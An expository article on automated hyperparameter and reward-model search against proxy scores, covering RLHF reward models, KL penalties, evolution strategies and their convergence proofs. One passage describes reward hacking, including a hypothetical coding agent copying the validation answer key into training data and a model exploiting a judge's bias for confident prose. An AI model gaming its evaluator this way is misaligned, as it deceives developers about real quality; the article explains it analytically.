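# Optimising against proxy scores in automated hyperparameter and reward-model search

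## Searching over training settings with an imperfect score

Hyperparameter optimisation means choosing the settings of a machine-learning system by trying many of them and comparing the results. A hyperparameter is a setting that developers fix before training begins, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Parameters are the numbers inside a neural network that training itself adjusts. Many developers still tune hyperparameters by hand, but a program can also do it by training a model with some settings, scoring the model, and using the score to decide what to try next.

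The score only approximates what the developers want. They may want an assistant that helps its users, but no program can measure that directly from a trained model, so the score might instead be accuracy on a few hundred questions or a rating from another model. A search that is good at raising this score can end with a worse system than one it discarded earlier. Whether more testing would catch the mistake depends on why the score was wrong.

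### The inner loop and the outer loop

Automated tuning nests one optimisation problem inside another. The inner loop is a single training run, which takes one configuration (one complete choice of the settings being searched) and produces one model. The outer loop is the search around it, and it repeats four steps:

1. The search program proposes a configuration.
2. The inner loop trains a model with it.
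3. An evaluator scores the trained model.
4. The program records the score and uses the record so far to propose again.

The loop stops when the budget runs out, and the developers usually keep the incumbent, the configuration with the best score so far. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, define an incumbent at every step, so a finished search produces a sequence of them. Because each incumbent has the best score up to that step, scores never get worse along the sequence, but the configurations' true quality can.

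*Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) calls the whole chain from settings to score the "response function". This function is awkward to optimise because usually nobody has a formula for it, and finding its value at a single point requires a training run. The inputs are irregular too: a learning rate is continuous, the number of layers is a whole number, the choice of optimiser is a category, and the width of a fifth layer is irrelevant in a network with four. Each run can take a lot of computation. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) quotes the developers of the language model Olmo 3 on one stage of its training, where they compared just four learning rates, each on 256 graphics processors for 36 hours.

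Merging the loops so that one optimiser adjusts parameters and settings together fails, although it would take less computation. Franceschi and colleagues give the example of regularisation, a penalty on large parameters that keeps a model from fitting accidents of its training data. The penalty increases the training loss, so an optimiser that can also adjust the penalty's strength sets it to the lowest available value, whatever the data, and the penalty no longer prevents overfitting. The outer loop therefore needs its own score, computed on data that the inner loop did not train on. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the same reason for separating the data, and classes the nested problem as bilevel programming.

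Careful developers split their data into three parts. The inner loop trains the model on the training set, and the outer loop scores each configuration on the validation set. The developers use the held-out set only after the search has ended. (Franceschi and colleagues use "held-out" for the validation set and call the untouched data a test set.) The validation set can't provide the final evaluation, because after two hundred configurations the winner is partly the one that happens to suit those particular questions. The held-out set becomes unreliable in the same way once someone dislikes the result and resumes the search.

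### Reward models, KL divergence and best-of-n

Training language models involves additional settings, most of which come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert describes RLHF in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements about which of two answers is better, and fit a reward model to those judgements. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

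A reward model is a model trained on preference judgements to give an output a numerical score. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, define it more broadly, as a parameterised function from a problem and a response to a number. The usual training method assumes that the probability of a judge preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the gap between their scores:

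P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two responses have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. A response that scores one point higher than the other has about a 73 per cent chance. Training adjusts the model so that its scores make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. Adding a hundred points to every score would leave these probabilities unchanged, so a reward of 7 is meaningful only in comparison with other rewards from the same model.

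Since a reward model only approximates human preferences, developers seldom let training chase its score freely. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage:

maximise (average reward) − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

KL divergence measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability for an output and the reference model's, averaged over the trained model's outputs. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows when the trained model gives high probability to outputs that the reference model would rarely produce. If the reference model begins half its answers with a certain word and the trained model begins nine in ten with it, that choice adds about 0.37 to the divergence, using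 natural logarithms. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point but leaves less room to raise the reward, and a person or an automated procedure has to choose the value.

Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model without further training or changes to the language model's parameters. The language model generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. This is still a small-scale search against a proxy, and n is another setting to tune.

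An outer loop for a language model might search over the learning rate, the batch size (how many examples feed each update), β, n and the reward weights, which are the coefficients that combine several reward terms into one. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) uses a typical combination, in which a helpfulness reward and a brevity reward are each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, multiplied by their weights and added.

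### Proxy score and true objective

Let x be a configuration, s(x) its proxy score and u(x) its true value, which is how well it meets the developers' true objective. The search has no access to u(x), so it uses s(x) to find configurations that score higher. Higher is better for both here, although much of the literature describes minimising an error instead.

A hypothetical company trains an assistant to answer school mathematics questions and wants the answers to be correct and brief. For each answer, let c be 1 if the final result matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. Let b be 1 − L/1,000, where L is the answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and 1,000 is the maximum length allowed. The inner loop trains on the reward (1 − w)c + wb, and a configuration x consists of a learning rate, a batch size, a β and a weight w.

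The company can't also use this reward as the outer loop's score, because the search would then choose w = 1, where only brevity counts and a model that replies to everything with a single token earns 0.999. Instead, the company scores every configuration by ½c + ½b, averaged over 400 validation questions, whatever weight the inner loop used. The true value u(x) is how much students learn from the answers.

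If u is on the same scale as s, the gap between them splits into parts:

s(x) = u(x) + m(x) + ε

Here ε is noise, which averages zero over repetitions, and m(x) is misspecification, which repetition does not reduce. Metrology has long made this distinction. The standard vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines random error as varying unpredictably across repeated measurements, and systematic error as staying constant or varying predictably. A search only needs to rank configurations, so m(x) does no harm if it is the same for every x, but it can distort the ranking if it favours some configurations over others.

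**Noise.** Suppose a configuration produces an assistant with 80 per cent accuracy over all the questions students might ask. On 400 random questions, the measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or two percentage points. Two configurations with this true accuracy, each scored on its own 400 questions, will differ by three points or more about three times in ten. The top score among many configurations is therefore likely to be partly due to luck.

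*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which arises because a language model answers the same question differently on different tries, from data noise, which arises because the evaluation contains only a sample of possible questions. The two variances add up to the total. Running the same 400 questions again averages away only the prediction noise. A model that always gave the same answer to the same question would get an identical score every time, but that score would still contain data noise. Reducing data noise takes new questions, about 1,600 in all to bring the standard error down to one point. If a search reuses one validation set throughout, the same chance selection of questions affects every evaluation, and within the search this effect looks just like a systematic error.

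Training also adds randomness, because the same configuration produces a different model with a different random seed. Lambert distinguishes this from evaluation noise, because a lucky training run can produce a model that really is better. The company benefits from that luck if it ships that model, but if it wants settings to reuse in later runs, the luck is noise and u(x) should mean the average over seeds.

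**Misspecification.** Now suppose there is no noise and the company has unlimited questions. Three configurations produce three assistants. One guesses, one works carefully but prints only a line or two, and one shows its working. Assume that each assistant's right answers are as long as its wrong ones.

| Assistant | Correct | Length in tokens | Score ½c + ½b | Score if brevity counts only when correct |
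|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 30% | 100 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Bare answers | 70% | 100 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Worked answers | 80% | 700 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

On the company's original score, the guesser beats the assistant that shows its working because a short wrong answer still gets the brevity points. The usual fix is to reward brevity only when the answer is correct. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* defines its brevity reward this way, and *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) does the same when it trains a model for conciseness. The last column applies this fix, and the guesser drops to the bottom. But the bare answers still score highest because the score doesn't measure explanation, even though these answers are wrong more often and a student learns little from them.

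If a score leaves out a quality, adding a term for it helps only as far as the term measures that quality accurately. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) rewards clarity by checking for explicit reasoning steps, marked by words such as "first" and "second", which a muddled answer can also contain.

More questions would measure 0.67 and 0.52 more precisely but wouldn't change their order. A held-out set wouldn't help either if the company scored it by the same rule, because the fault is in the rule rather than the data. Lambert uses this point to separate overfitting from over-optimisation. An overfitted model does well on its training data and badly on fresh data for the same task. In over-optimisation, the model really does keep improving on the proxy score, but its performance on the true objective has begun to fall.

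**An exploitable evaluator.** So far, the search could only consult a fixed scoring rule, but sometimes the searcher can also interfere with the scoring. Suppose the company replaces its numerical search with a coding agent, a language model that edits and runs programs. The agent can rewrite the training script and open the folder containing the answer key. A configuration that copies the 400 validation answers into the training data will score close to perfect on correctness without helping students. The score now depends on both x and what the searcher has done to the scoring process, so nobody could have tabulated the error before the search began.

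The inner loop can exploit an evaluator too. If answers are marked by a judge model instead of an answer key, and the judge overrates confident prose, reinforcement learning may train the model to exploit that bias. A small β lets it do so to a greater degree. The outer loop then records high scores at small β and tries more settings in that range. The search can therefore select for training runs that produce misleading answers, even though it only adjusts four numbers and can't open the answer file.

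The line between misspecification and exploitation is partly a matter of convention. Both can lead to reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a reward through behaviour that defeats the reward's purpose. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into cases where the reward itself is flawed and cases where a loosely constrained environment lets the agent bypass the task, and calls the boundary fuzzy. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) draws a sharper line between tampering, which is inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward, and merely gaming a reward function. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sorts cases by what the model exploits, including the judge, the tests and logs around the task, and surface features such as length. A judge that favours confident prose falls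 between misspecification and exploitation. It is misspecified because its bias was there from the start, but a capable model can also probe it for worse weaknesses that nobody had listed.

The distinction matters because developers who distrust a score tend to start by measuring again. Averaging k independent repetitions, with fresh questions and fresh seeds, reduces noise by dividing the variance of the error by k. It does nothing about misspecification, which requires a better rule or a check by some other standard. With an exploitable evaluator, the outcome depends on what the repetition changes. Fresh questions expose the agent that copied the answer key, because its score collapses on them, but not the assistant that charms the judge, as long as the same judge marks the new answers. If the searcher has altered the scoring script, every repetition that runs through the script returns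 the altered number.

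## How an evolution strategy updates its search

The harm a wrong score does also depends on how the search uses it. An evolution strategy (ES) samples candidates from a probability distribution, scores them, and shifts the distribution towards the ones that scored well. Some versions use only the candidates' ranking by score, while others use the score values, so the same faulty score can distort the update in one version and have no effect in another.

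### One generation

The standard version is the (μ/μ_w, λ)-ES. Each generation has λ candidates, the best μ of them become parents, and the subscript w means that the parents count with unequal weights. Between generations the program stores only a mean m, the current centre of the search, and a step size σ, the spread of the candidates around it. (This m is unrelated to the misspecification term m(x), and the parents' weights are unrelated to reward weights.) Gissler (2026), in *Linear convergence of evolution strategies to local minima*, writes the update compactly for a score to be minimised. With higher scores counting as better, one generation goes like this:

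1. The program draws λ random vectors U from a standard normal distribution, with one coordinate per setting, and forms the candidates x = m + σU.
2. The inner loop trains a model for each candidate, and the evaluator scores it.
3. The program sorts the candidates from best to worst and averages the draws of the best μ: Y = w₁U₁ + … + w_μU_μ, where U₁ belongs to the best candidate.
4. It moves the mean: m ← m + cσY.
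5. It adjusts the step size: σ ← σ × exp[(|Y|² / (d|w|²) − 1) / 2D].

Here d is the number of settings, |w|² is the sum of the squared weights, c is a learning rate that is usually 1, and D is a damping constant that limits how fast σ can change. The weights are positive, add up to one and decrease from the best candidate to the worst. Gissler's experiments use weights proportional to log(μ + 1) − log i for the i-th best candidate.

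The fifth step compares the length of Y with the length expected if the scores were pure noise. In that case, the parents would be a random pick, and the average value of |Y|² would be exactly d|w|². If Y is longer than expected, the best candidates lay in similar directions, which suggests that the optimum is some way off, and σ grows. If the best candidates lay on opposite sides of the mean, their draws cancel, Y is short, and σ shrinks.

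Suppose the company with the mathematics assistant searches over two settings, the learning rate and the weight decay (how strongly training pulls the parameters towards zero). It searches on a base-10 logarithmic scale, because doubling a learning rate tends to matter about as much at 0.0001 as at 0.001. The search starts with σ = 0.5, four candidates, two parents and m = (−4, −2), which means a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.01.

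| Candidate | Draw U | Learning rate | Weight decay | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0.8, −0.4) | 0.00025 | 0.0063 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Q | (−1.2, 0.6) | 0.000025 | 0.020 | 0.58 | 0 |
| R | (1.6, 1.0) | 0.00063 | 0.032 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| S | (−0.2, −1.4) | 0.000079 | 0.0020 | 0.66 | 0 |

R and P become the parents, so Y = 0.73 × (1.6, 1.0) + 0.27 × (0.8, −0.4) = (1.38, 0.62). With c = 1, the mean moves by half of Y to (−3.31, −1.69), which is a learning rate of about 0.0005 and a weight decay of about 0.02. The squared length |Y|² is 2.30, which is 1.90 times the average under random selection (2 × 0.61, or 1.21). With D = 1, the program therefore multiplies σ by e^0.45, raising it from 0.5 to 0.78. If P and Q had been the best two, in that order, Y would have been only (0.26, −0.13), because their draws point in exactly opposite directions and partly cancel, and σ would have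 fallen to 0.31.

The program then discards all four candidates, including R, and samples the next four from the new distribution. Nobody has trained a model at the new mean. At the end of a search, the developers can keep either the incumbent, whose score may be due to luck, or the final mean, which has not been scored but reflects the rankings of many generations.

Four candidates keep the arithmetic short but are too few in practice. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) sets the default number of candidates at 4 plus three times the natural logarithm of the number of settings, rounded down, which gives 6 candidates for two settings and 12 for nineteen. Hansen advises against using fewer and suggests an initial step size of about 0.3 times the width of the range in which the optimum should lie.

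If the scores carry no information, the mean and the logarithm of σ wander without bias in any direction. The search doesn't collapse onto a random point, but σ can still shrink by chance, so a small σ is poor evidence that the search has found anything. For noisy scores, Hansen mentions setting c below 1, which allows wider sampling for the same movement of the mean. A larger population also tends to make the search more robust, but slows progress.

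### Learning the shape of the distribution

The distribution described so far has the same spread in every direction, which works badly when settings interact. Suppose the score depends mainly on the product of learning rate and weight decay, so doubling one and halving the other barely changes it. On logarithmic axes, the good configurations form a narrow diagonal ridge. A small σ keeps candidates on the ridge but makes the search move along it slowly, while a large σ puts most candidates off the ridge.

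Covariance matrix adaptation, which turns an ES into CMA-ES, lets the distribution stretch and tilt. The program samples from a normal distribution with covariance σ²C, where C is a d × d matrix. The diagonal entries of C control how widely each setting varies, and the other entries control how the settings vary together. On the ridge, a well-adapted C has a negative entry for learning rate and weight decay, so candidates with a higher learning rate usually get a lower weight decay. On a quadratic score, the ideal C is proportional to the inverse of the matrix of curvatures, which makes the search equivalent to one on a score that curves equally in every direction.

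*Natural Gradient Interpretation of Rank-One Update in CMA-ES* writes the update as two corrections to the old matrix, which is the easiest form to follow:

C ← C + c₁(ppᵀ − C) + c_μ Σ wᵢ(yᵢyᵢᵀ − C)

The first correction to C is the rank-one update, which uses a single vector p, the evolution path. The second is the rank-μ update, which uses all the parents of the current generation. The vector yᵢ is the step from the old mean to the i-th best candidate, divided by σ. As a covariance matrix, yᵢyᵢᵀ has variance only along that step, so mixing a little of it into C makes similar steps more likely in the next generation.

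The path is a fading sum of the mean's recent moves:

p ← (1 − c_p)p + √(c_p(2 − c_p)μ_eff) × (new m − old m) / σ

Here μ_eff = 1/|w|² is the effective number of parents (1.65 in the worked generation), and the square root only keeps the length of p comparable over time. CMA-ES needs the path because yyᵀ is the same matrix for y and −y, so a mean that moves steadily east gives the same products as one that alternates between east and west. In the path, the steady moves add up and the alternating ones cancel, so the rank-one update stretches the distribution much more for steady progress. Hansen finds the rank-one update particularly important in small populations and the rank-μ update in large ones.

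His default formulas give c₁ ≈ 0.16 and c_μ ≈ 0.03 for the worked generation. Applied to the two parents alone, they raise the correlation between the learning rate and the weight decay from zero to about +0.2. That sign would be wrong if the diagonal ridge were real. Four scores are weak evidence about shape, so the rates have to be small and C has to average over many generations. The rates are roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of settings.

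The covariance matrix C can adapt slowly relative to a realistic budget. In *CMA-ES for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2016) tuned 19 settings of an image classifier on 30 graphics processors, with one candidate per processor in each generation. A thousand half-hour training runs took about 17 hours in parallel but made up only 33 generations. Under Hansen's defaults, C would have a memory of about 30 generations in a search of that size, so it had time to adapt roughly once. Much of the search's progress probably came from moving the mean and adjusting σ.

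CMA-ES also uses a path to control the step size σ. This path is a second fading sum of past steps, rescaled by C so that every direction counts equally. CMA-ES compares its length with the length expected under random selection. Gissler's rule is a simpler version with a memory of one generation, which makes convergence easier to prove. Hansen warns that even the full rule fails to find near-optimal step sizes when the score is very noisy.

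Hansen's current defaults for CMA-ES also give negative weights to the worse half of the candidates when updating the covariance matrix C, which shrinks the distribution along directions that led to bad results. The ranking within that half therefore affects the distribution's shape, but not where the mean moves next.

### A fixed spread for large networks

A symmetric d × d matrix has d(d + 1)/2 separate entries, which is 190 for nineteen settings but about 5 × 10¹⁷ for a network with a billion parameters. An ES that does the inner loop's job of training the network therefore needs something much simpler than a full matrix.

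Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, gave every parameter the same spread σ and kept it fixed. They saw no benefit from adapting it during training. Instead of choosing parents, their basic update adds up all the perturbations, each multiplied by its score:

θ ← θ + α × (1/Nσ) Σ Fₙεₙ

Here θ is the list of the network's parameters, α is a learning rate, N is the number of candidates, εₙ is the n-th random perturbation (not the evaluation noise ε), and Fₙ is the score of the network with parameters θ + σεₙ. On average, the sum points in the direction that most increases the mean score over the distribution around θ. This works even when the score changes abruptly and has no usable slope, because averaging over the distribution smooths it.

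Smoothing changes the search's objective, so a broad region of fairly good scores can beat a narrow peak. *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (Ackermann and Peluchetti, 2026) illustrates this on a standard test function with a sharp optimum at (1, 1) and a wide, flat valley near the origin. As σ grows, the best point of the smoothed function moves from the true optimum into the valley.

The method also needs very little communication between machines. If they all know each other's random seeds, each can reconstruct every perturbation, so a machine only has to send the others one number, its score. Salimans and colleagues ran the method on up to 1,440 parallel workers.

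Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied a stripped-down version to language models with billions of parameters, using only 30 candidates per generation:

θ ← θ + α × (1/N) Σ Zₙεₙ

This variant absorbs the factor 1/σ into α and replaces each raw score Rₙ with its z-score, Zₙ = (Rₙ − mean) / standard deviation, where the mean and standard deviation are those of the 30 scores in that generation. The update moves θ towards candidates with above-average scores and away from those with below-average scores, so low scores affect it as much as high ones.

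### What each variant takes from the score

Replacing every score s with h(s), where h is any increasing function, leaves the candidates in the same order, so a rank-based ES makes exactly the same moves. The company could square its (positive) scores, take their logarithms or compress everything above 0.7 into a narrow range without changing how the (μ/μ_w, λ)-ES or CMA-ES behaves. A misspecified score can mislead such a search only by ranking candidates wrongly, which it never does if it is an increasing function of the true value.

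Methods that use the size of the scores are more sensitive to how the scores are transformed. In *Convergence Analysis of the Hessian Estimation Evolution Strategy*, Glasmachers and Krause (2020) compare CMA-ES with a related method that estimates curvature from score values. Their method behaves identically after a transformation only if each score *s* becomes *a*·*s* + *b*, with *a* positive, as when a fraction is converted to a percentage. The z-score ES has the same limit, since it cancels a shift or a change of units but not a transformation that stretches some gaps between scores more than others.

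Rank invariance applies only to the final score. Suppose one configuration earns a reward of 1 on every answer, and another earns 0 on half its answers and 3 on the rest. The second has the higher average, 1.5 against 1. Taking the square root of each reward before averaging reverses the ranking, because the first still averages 1 but the second falls to 0.87. Transforming one term of a weighted sum, such as the brevity term, can also change the ranking.

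An evolution strategy (ES) compares candidates only within a generation. If the company switches to a stricter judge between two generations, and the new judge lowers every score by the same amount, a rank-based or z-score ES makes the same update as it would have under the old judge. The switch does distort the record of the incumbent, because that record compares scores from different generations.

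**Outliers.** Suppose one of 30 candidates scores higher than the other 29, which all tie. Its z-score is √29, or about 5.4, and each of the others gets about −0.19. A lead of 0.01 and a lead of a million both give 5.4, the largest z-score possible among 30 candidates. Normalising therefore limits an outlier's influence, which would be unlimited with raw scores. But that single perturbation still contributes, on average, about 97 per cent of the update's squared length, so θ moves almost straight towards that candidate (or away from it, if its score is lower than the rest). In a rank-based ES with 15 parents and Gissler's weights, the top candidate would get about 20 per cent of the weight, however far ahead it was.

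A failed run has a similar effect. Suppose candidate Q in the worked generation had crashed and the script had recorded a score of 0:

| Candidate | Score | Parent weight | z-score | z-score if Q crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.74 | 0.73 | 1.11 | 0.69 |
| P | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| S | 0.66 | 0 | −0.21 | 0.43 |
| Q | 0.58 | 0 | −1.53 | −1.72 |

The crash doesn't change the rank-based update, because Q was already last, but it does change the z-score update. Before the crash, the average of Zₙεₙ is (1.04, 0.06), a large increase in learning rate and a slight one in weight decay. Afterwards it is (0.89, −0.30), so the search now lowers the weight decay. The zero lowers the mean score so much that S, which was below average, is now above it and gets a positive weight in the update.

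The usual remedy is to keep the fixed-spread update but replace the scores with ranks. In the version that Ackermann and Peluchetti describe, each candidate's value becomes its rank divided by N, minus 0.5. Salimans and colleagues used a rank transformation to remove the influence of outliers, and found that it also made the search less likely to settle early in a poor local optimum. *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012) reports that extreme scores can cause premature convergence and numerical instability, and that rank-based transformations worked best. The exact formula seems to matter less. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) reports that the choice was not crucial as long as the formula was monotonic and based on ranks. Qiu and colleagues left ranking out to keep their algorithm simple.

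Ranks also discard the margins between scores, so a candidate that wins by a lot gets no more weight than one that wins narrowly. When scores tie, a sorting program still has to put them in some order, and Gissler's algorithm uses the index of the sample. If 29 candidates tie, their order is arbitrary, and ranking turns it into differences that the scores don't contain. Accuracy on a small validation set easily produces ties. Hansen recommends treating a flat set of scores as a reason to stop and reconsider the score.

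It isn't settled which of the two approaches is better, and some developers use another search to choose. *Learning Synthetic Environments and Reward Networks for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses an ES in the outer loop to learn reward functions for other agents. It lists eight ways of transforming scores, some based on values and some on ranks, and includes the choice of transformation as one of the settings to tune.

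Neither approach protects against an exploit that works every time, such as confident prose that the judge overrates. The search moves towards such an exploit as steadily as towards a real improvement.

### Categories, bounds and crashed runs

A normal distribution produces real numbers, but many settings, such as batch size, must be whole numbers. Loshchilov and Hutter scaled all 19 of their settings to run from 0 to 1 and converted each value before training. For example, a coordinate x became a batch size of 2^(4+4x), which runs from 16 to 256. They treated whole numbers with a wide range, such as the number of filters in a layer, as continuous. Rounding causes trouble when the range is narrow, because once σ is much smaller than the gap between allowed values, every candidate may round to the same value, and the ranking then provides no information about that setting.

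A categorical setting, such as the choice of optimiser, has no natural order, so the mean of two optimisers is meaningless. The simplest solution is to run a separate search for each category, which is practical only when there are few. An evolution strategy can also search a mixed space directly. *Dark Quest II* (2026) uses CMA-ES to tune a neural network's discrete and continuous settings together. The method was chosen partly because the settings interacted strongly and the scores were noisy.

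A candidate can fall outside the allowed range, for example with a dropout rate below zero. If the program moves it to the nearest legal value and updates as if it had sampled that value, σ can diverge or shrink too fast, because the update assumes normally distributed samples. Hansen suggests resampling until the candidate is legal, if the optimum is not too close to the boundary. Another option is to score the nearest legal configuration, subtract a penalty that grows with the candidate's distance from it, and use the original candidate in the update.

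In a rank-based ES, a crashed run can be given any score below those of all the successful runs. If more than half the runs crash, some crashed runs become parents and their order starts to matter. Hansen's formula for illegal candidates can be adapted to this case. It makes the score worse the further a candidate lies from a configuration known to work, so the search moves back towards that configuration. In a z-score ES, by contrast, any number recorded for a crash changes the weight of every other candidate.

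## What convergence proofs guarantee and where they stop

Researchers have proved that evolution strategies reach an optimum, and how long this takes, for a slowly growing set of functions. Neither is evident from the update rules alone. Most of this work minimises, so f here is a loss (a proxy score with its sign flipped) and x* is the point where f is lowest. The proofs assume exact evaluations of f, except for those discussed later that allow noise.

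### Linear convergence

Morinaga and Sakuma (2021), in *Convergence Rate of the (1+1)-Evolution Strategy*, give a formal definition. Let m_t be the mean after t generations. The search converges linearly if there is a constant A > 0 such that, with probability one,

(1/t) × log(|m_t − x*| / |m₀ − x*|) → −A as t → ∞

Averaged over a long run, the distance to the optimum then shrinks by a factor of e^−A per generation. If A is 0.105, the factor is 0.9, and each tenfold reduction takes about 22 generations. The logarithm of the distance plots as roughly a straight line sloping down.

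Toure, Auger and Hansen (2021) note in *Global linear convergence of Evolution Strategies with recombination on scaling-invariant functions* that a search that only compares candidates cannot converge faster than linearly. Roughly, a ranking of λ candidates carries limited information, so each generation can determine only a limited number of further digits of the optimum x*. But linear convergence is defined in the limit, so a search could make no progress for ten thousand generations and still satisfy the definition.

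### One candidate at a time

The oldest proofs concern the (1+1)-ES, which keeps a single point and samples one candidate around it in each iteration. If the candidate is at least as good, it replaces the point and the step size σ grows. Otherwise the point stays and σ shrinks. Under the one-fifth rule, four failures shrink σ by as much as one success increases it, so σ holds steady when one candidate in five succeeds.

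Jägersküpper proved linear convergence on the sphere function, f(x) = |x|², which curves equally in every direction. On this function, A is proportional to 1/d, where d is the number of settings, so doubling the settings doubles the number of training runs needed. Morinaga and Sakuma extended the analysis to every convex quadratic function and showed that A is at least of order L/Tr(H), where H is the matrix of curvatures, L is the curvature in the flattest direction, and Tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures.

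In a search over nineteen settings, L/Tr(H) is 1/19 if all directions curve equally. It is 1/118 if one direction curves 100 times as sharply as the other eighteen, and 1/1,801 if eighteen directions curve 100 times as sharply as the last one. The sharpest curvature is 100 times the flattest in both of these uneven cases, but many sharp directions keep σ small, so the search needs a great many steps along the flat one.

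Morinaga, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence Rate of the (1+1)-ES on Locally Strongly Convex and Lipschitz Smooth Functions*, dropped the requirement that f be quadratic and required only that its curvature stay between a positive lower limit L and an upper limit U. Their bound is weaker, with A at least of order L/(dU). They also proved that A can't exceed 1/d. In the long run, each tenfold reduction in distance with nineteen settings therefore takes at least 44 sequential training runs, even on the best-shaped function.

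### Distance measured in step sizes

Toure and colleagues gave the first proof for an ES that averages several parents, the (μ/μ_w, λ)-ES of the previous section. Their method follows a single quantity:

z = (m − x*) / σ

The normalised process z is the mean's displacement from the optimum divided by the step size σ. Suppose the mean is 8 units from the optimum and σ is 2, so |z| is 4. Later the mean is 0.08 units away and σ is 0.02, so |z| is 4 again. On the sphere function, the second case is a copy of the first at a hundredth of the scale, and the same random draws produce the same ranking of candidates.

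The same holds for any scaling-invariant function. On such a function, enlarging or shrinking the picture around x* never changes which of two points is better. Formally, f(x* + x) ≤ f(x* + y) exactly when f(x* + ax) ≤ f(x* + ay), for every a > 0. The next value of z then depends only on the current value and the new draws, which makes z a Markov chain. If Γ is the factor by which a generation multiplies σ, the chain moves by

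z ← (z + cY) / Γ

Here Y is the weighted average of the parents' draws and c the learning rate of the mean, as before.

The step-size rule moves |z| away from both extremes. When |z| is large, the optimum is many steps away and f is roughly linear across the candidates, so σ grows and |z| falls. When |z| is small, the candidates surround the optimum, so σ shrinks and |z| rises. Toure and colleagues proved that the chain settles into a stationary distribution, so its long-run behaviour does not depend on its starting point.

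The rate follows from bookkeeping. The distance to the optimum is σ times |z|, and σ is its starting value times all the factors Γ so far, so

(1/t) log|m_t − x*| = (1/t) log σ₀ + (1/t) Σ log Γ + (1/t) log|z_t|

The first and last terms on the right vanish as t grows, the last because a stable z doesn't grow or shrink exponentially. The middle term is an average over the chain's history, so by the law of large numbers it converges to a constant, −A. The distance and the step size therefore change at the same rate.

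This argument doesn't prove that A is positive, because z would also be stable if the mean and step size both grew without limit in proportion. Toure and colleagues determined the sign of A by simulation. Gissler has since proved that A is positive on quadratic functions if c is small enough and cD is large enough, where D is the damping constant. The mean then approaches the optimum faster than σ can change, so the chain spends nearly all its time at small |z|, where σ shrinks on average.

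The theorem also requires σ to grow on average when f is linear. The worked generation in the previous section, with four candidates and weights of 0.73 and 0.27, meets this condition because the squared length of Y along the slope averages 1.08, more than the 0.61 it averages under random selection. With two candidates and one parent, both averages are exactly 1, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Scaling-invariant functions can be discontinuous and have oddly shaped level sets, but the theorem covers only those with a single optimum. The word "global" in the paper's title means that the search converges from any starting point, not that it picks the best of several optima.

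### Adapting the covariance matrix

CMA-ES is harder to analyse because its covariance matrix could stretch without limit in some direction. Earlier proofs assumed that the matrix's eigenvalues stay between fixed bounds, which CMA-ES doesn't ensure.

Glasmachers and Krause avoided the difficulty by changing the algorithm to estimate the curvature in each direction from pairs of points on opposite sides of the mean. They proved that the covariance matrix converges to a multiple of the inverse of H, after which the search behaves as if on a sphere. The search converges linearly on every convex quadratic function at a rate that doesn't depend on the curvatures, so it would eventually be equally fast on the three nineteen-setting examples above. But the curvature estimate divides a difference between scores by σ², so noise of a fixed size would overwhelm the estimate as σ shrinks.

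*Irreducibility of nonsmooth state-space models with an application to CMA-ES* (2024) defines a larger Markov chain for CMA-ES itself, the most widely used evolution strategy. The chain contains the normalised mean, both evolution paths, and the covariance matrix divided by a measure of its overall size. In a 2024 doctoral thesis, Gissler then proved linear convergence on ellipsoidal functions, whose level sets are ellipsoids around a single optimum. This class is narrow, and the loss from a real training run is unlikely to belong to it.

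### Functions with several local minima

If f has several local minima, it isn't scaling-invariant. The ranking of the candidates then also depends on σ, so the normalised process is no longer a Markov chain. Gissler's 2026 paper avoids this problem by using the fact that a smooth function is approximately quadratic near a minimum.

The proof compares a search on f with a search on the bowl that matches f's curvature at x*, using the same random draws for both. As long as both searches rank their candidates in the same order, they make identical moves. The chance that the rankings differ falls as σ shrinks, and σ shrinks geometrically on the bowl. The chances for all future generations therefore add up to a finite total, and starting with a small enough σ makes that total as small as desired.

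The theorem applies if, near x*, f has continuous second derivatives, curves upwards in every direction, and has curvature that doesn't change too abruptly. It places no conditions on f elsewhere. For any failure probability, say 1 per cent, there is a starting distance and an initial step size below which the (μ/μ_w, λ)-ES converges linearly to x* with at least 99 per cent probability, at the rate it would have on the bowl. Convergence to x* isn't certain, because a normal distribution always has some chance of producing candidates far away, near some other minimum.

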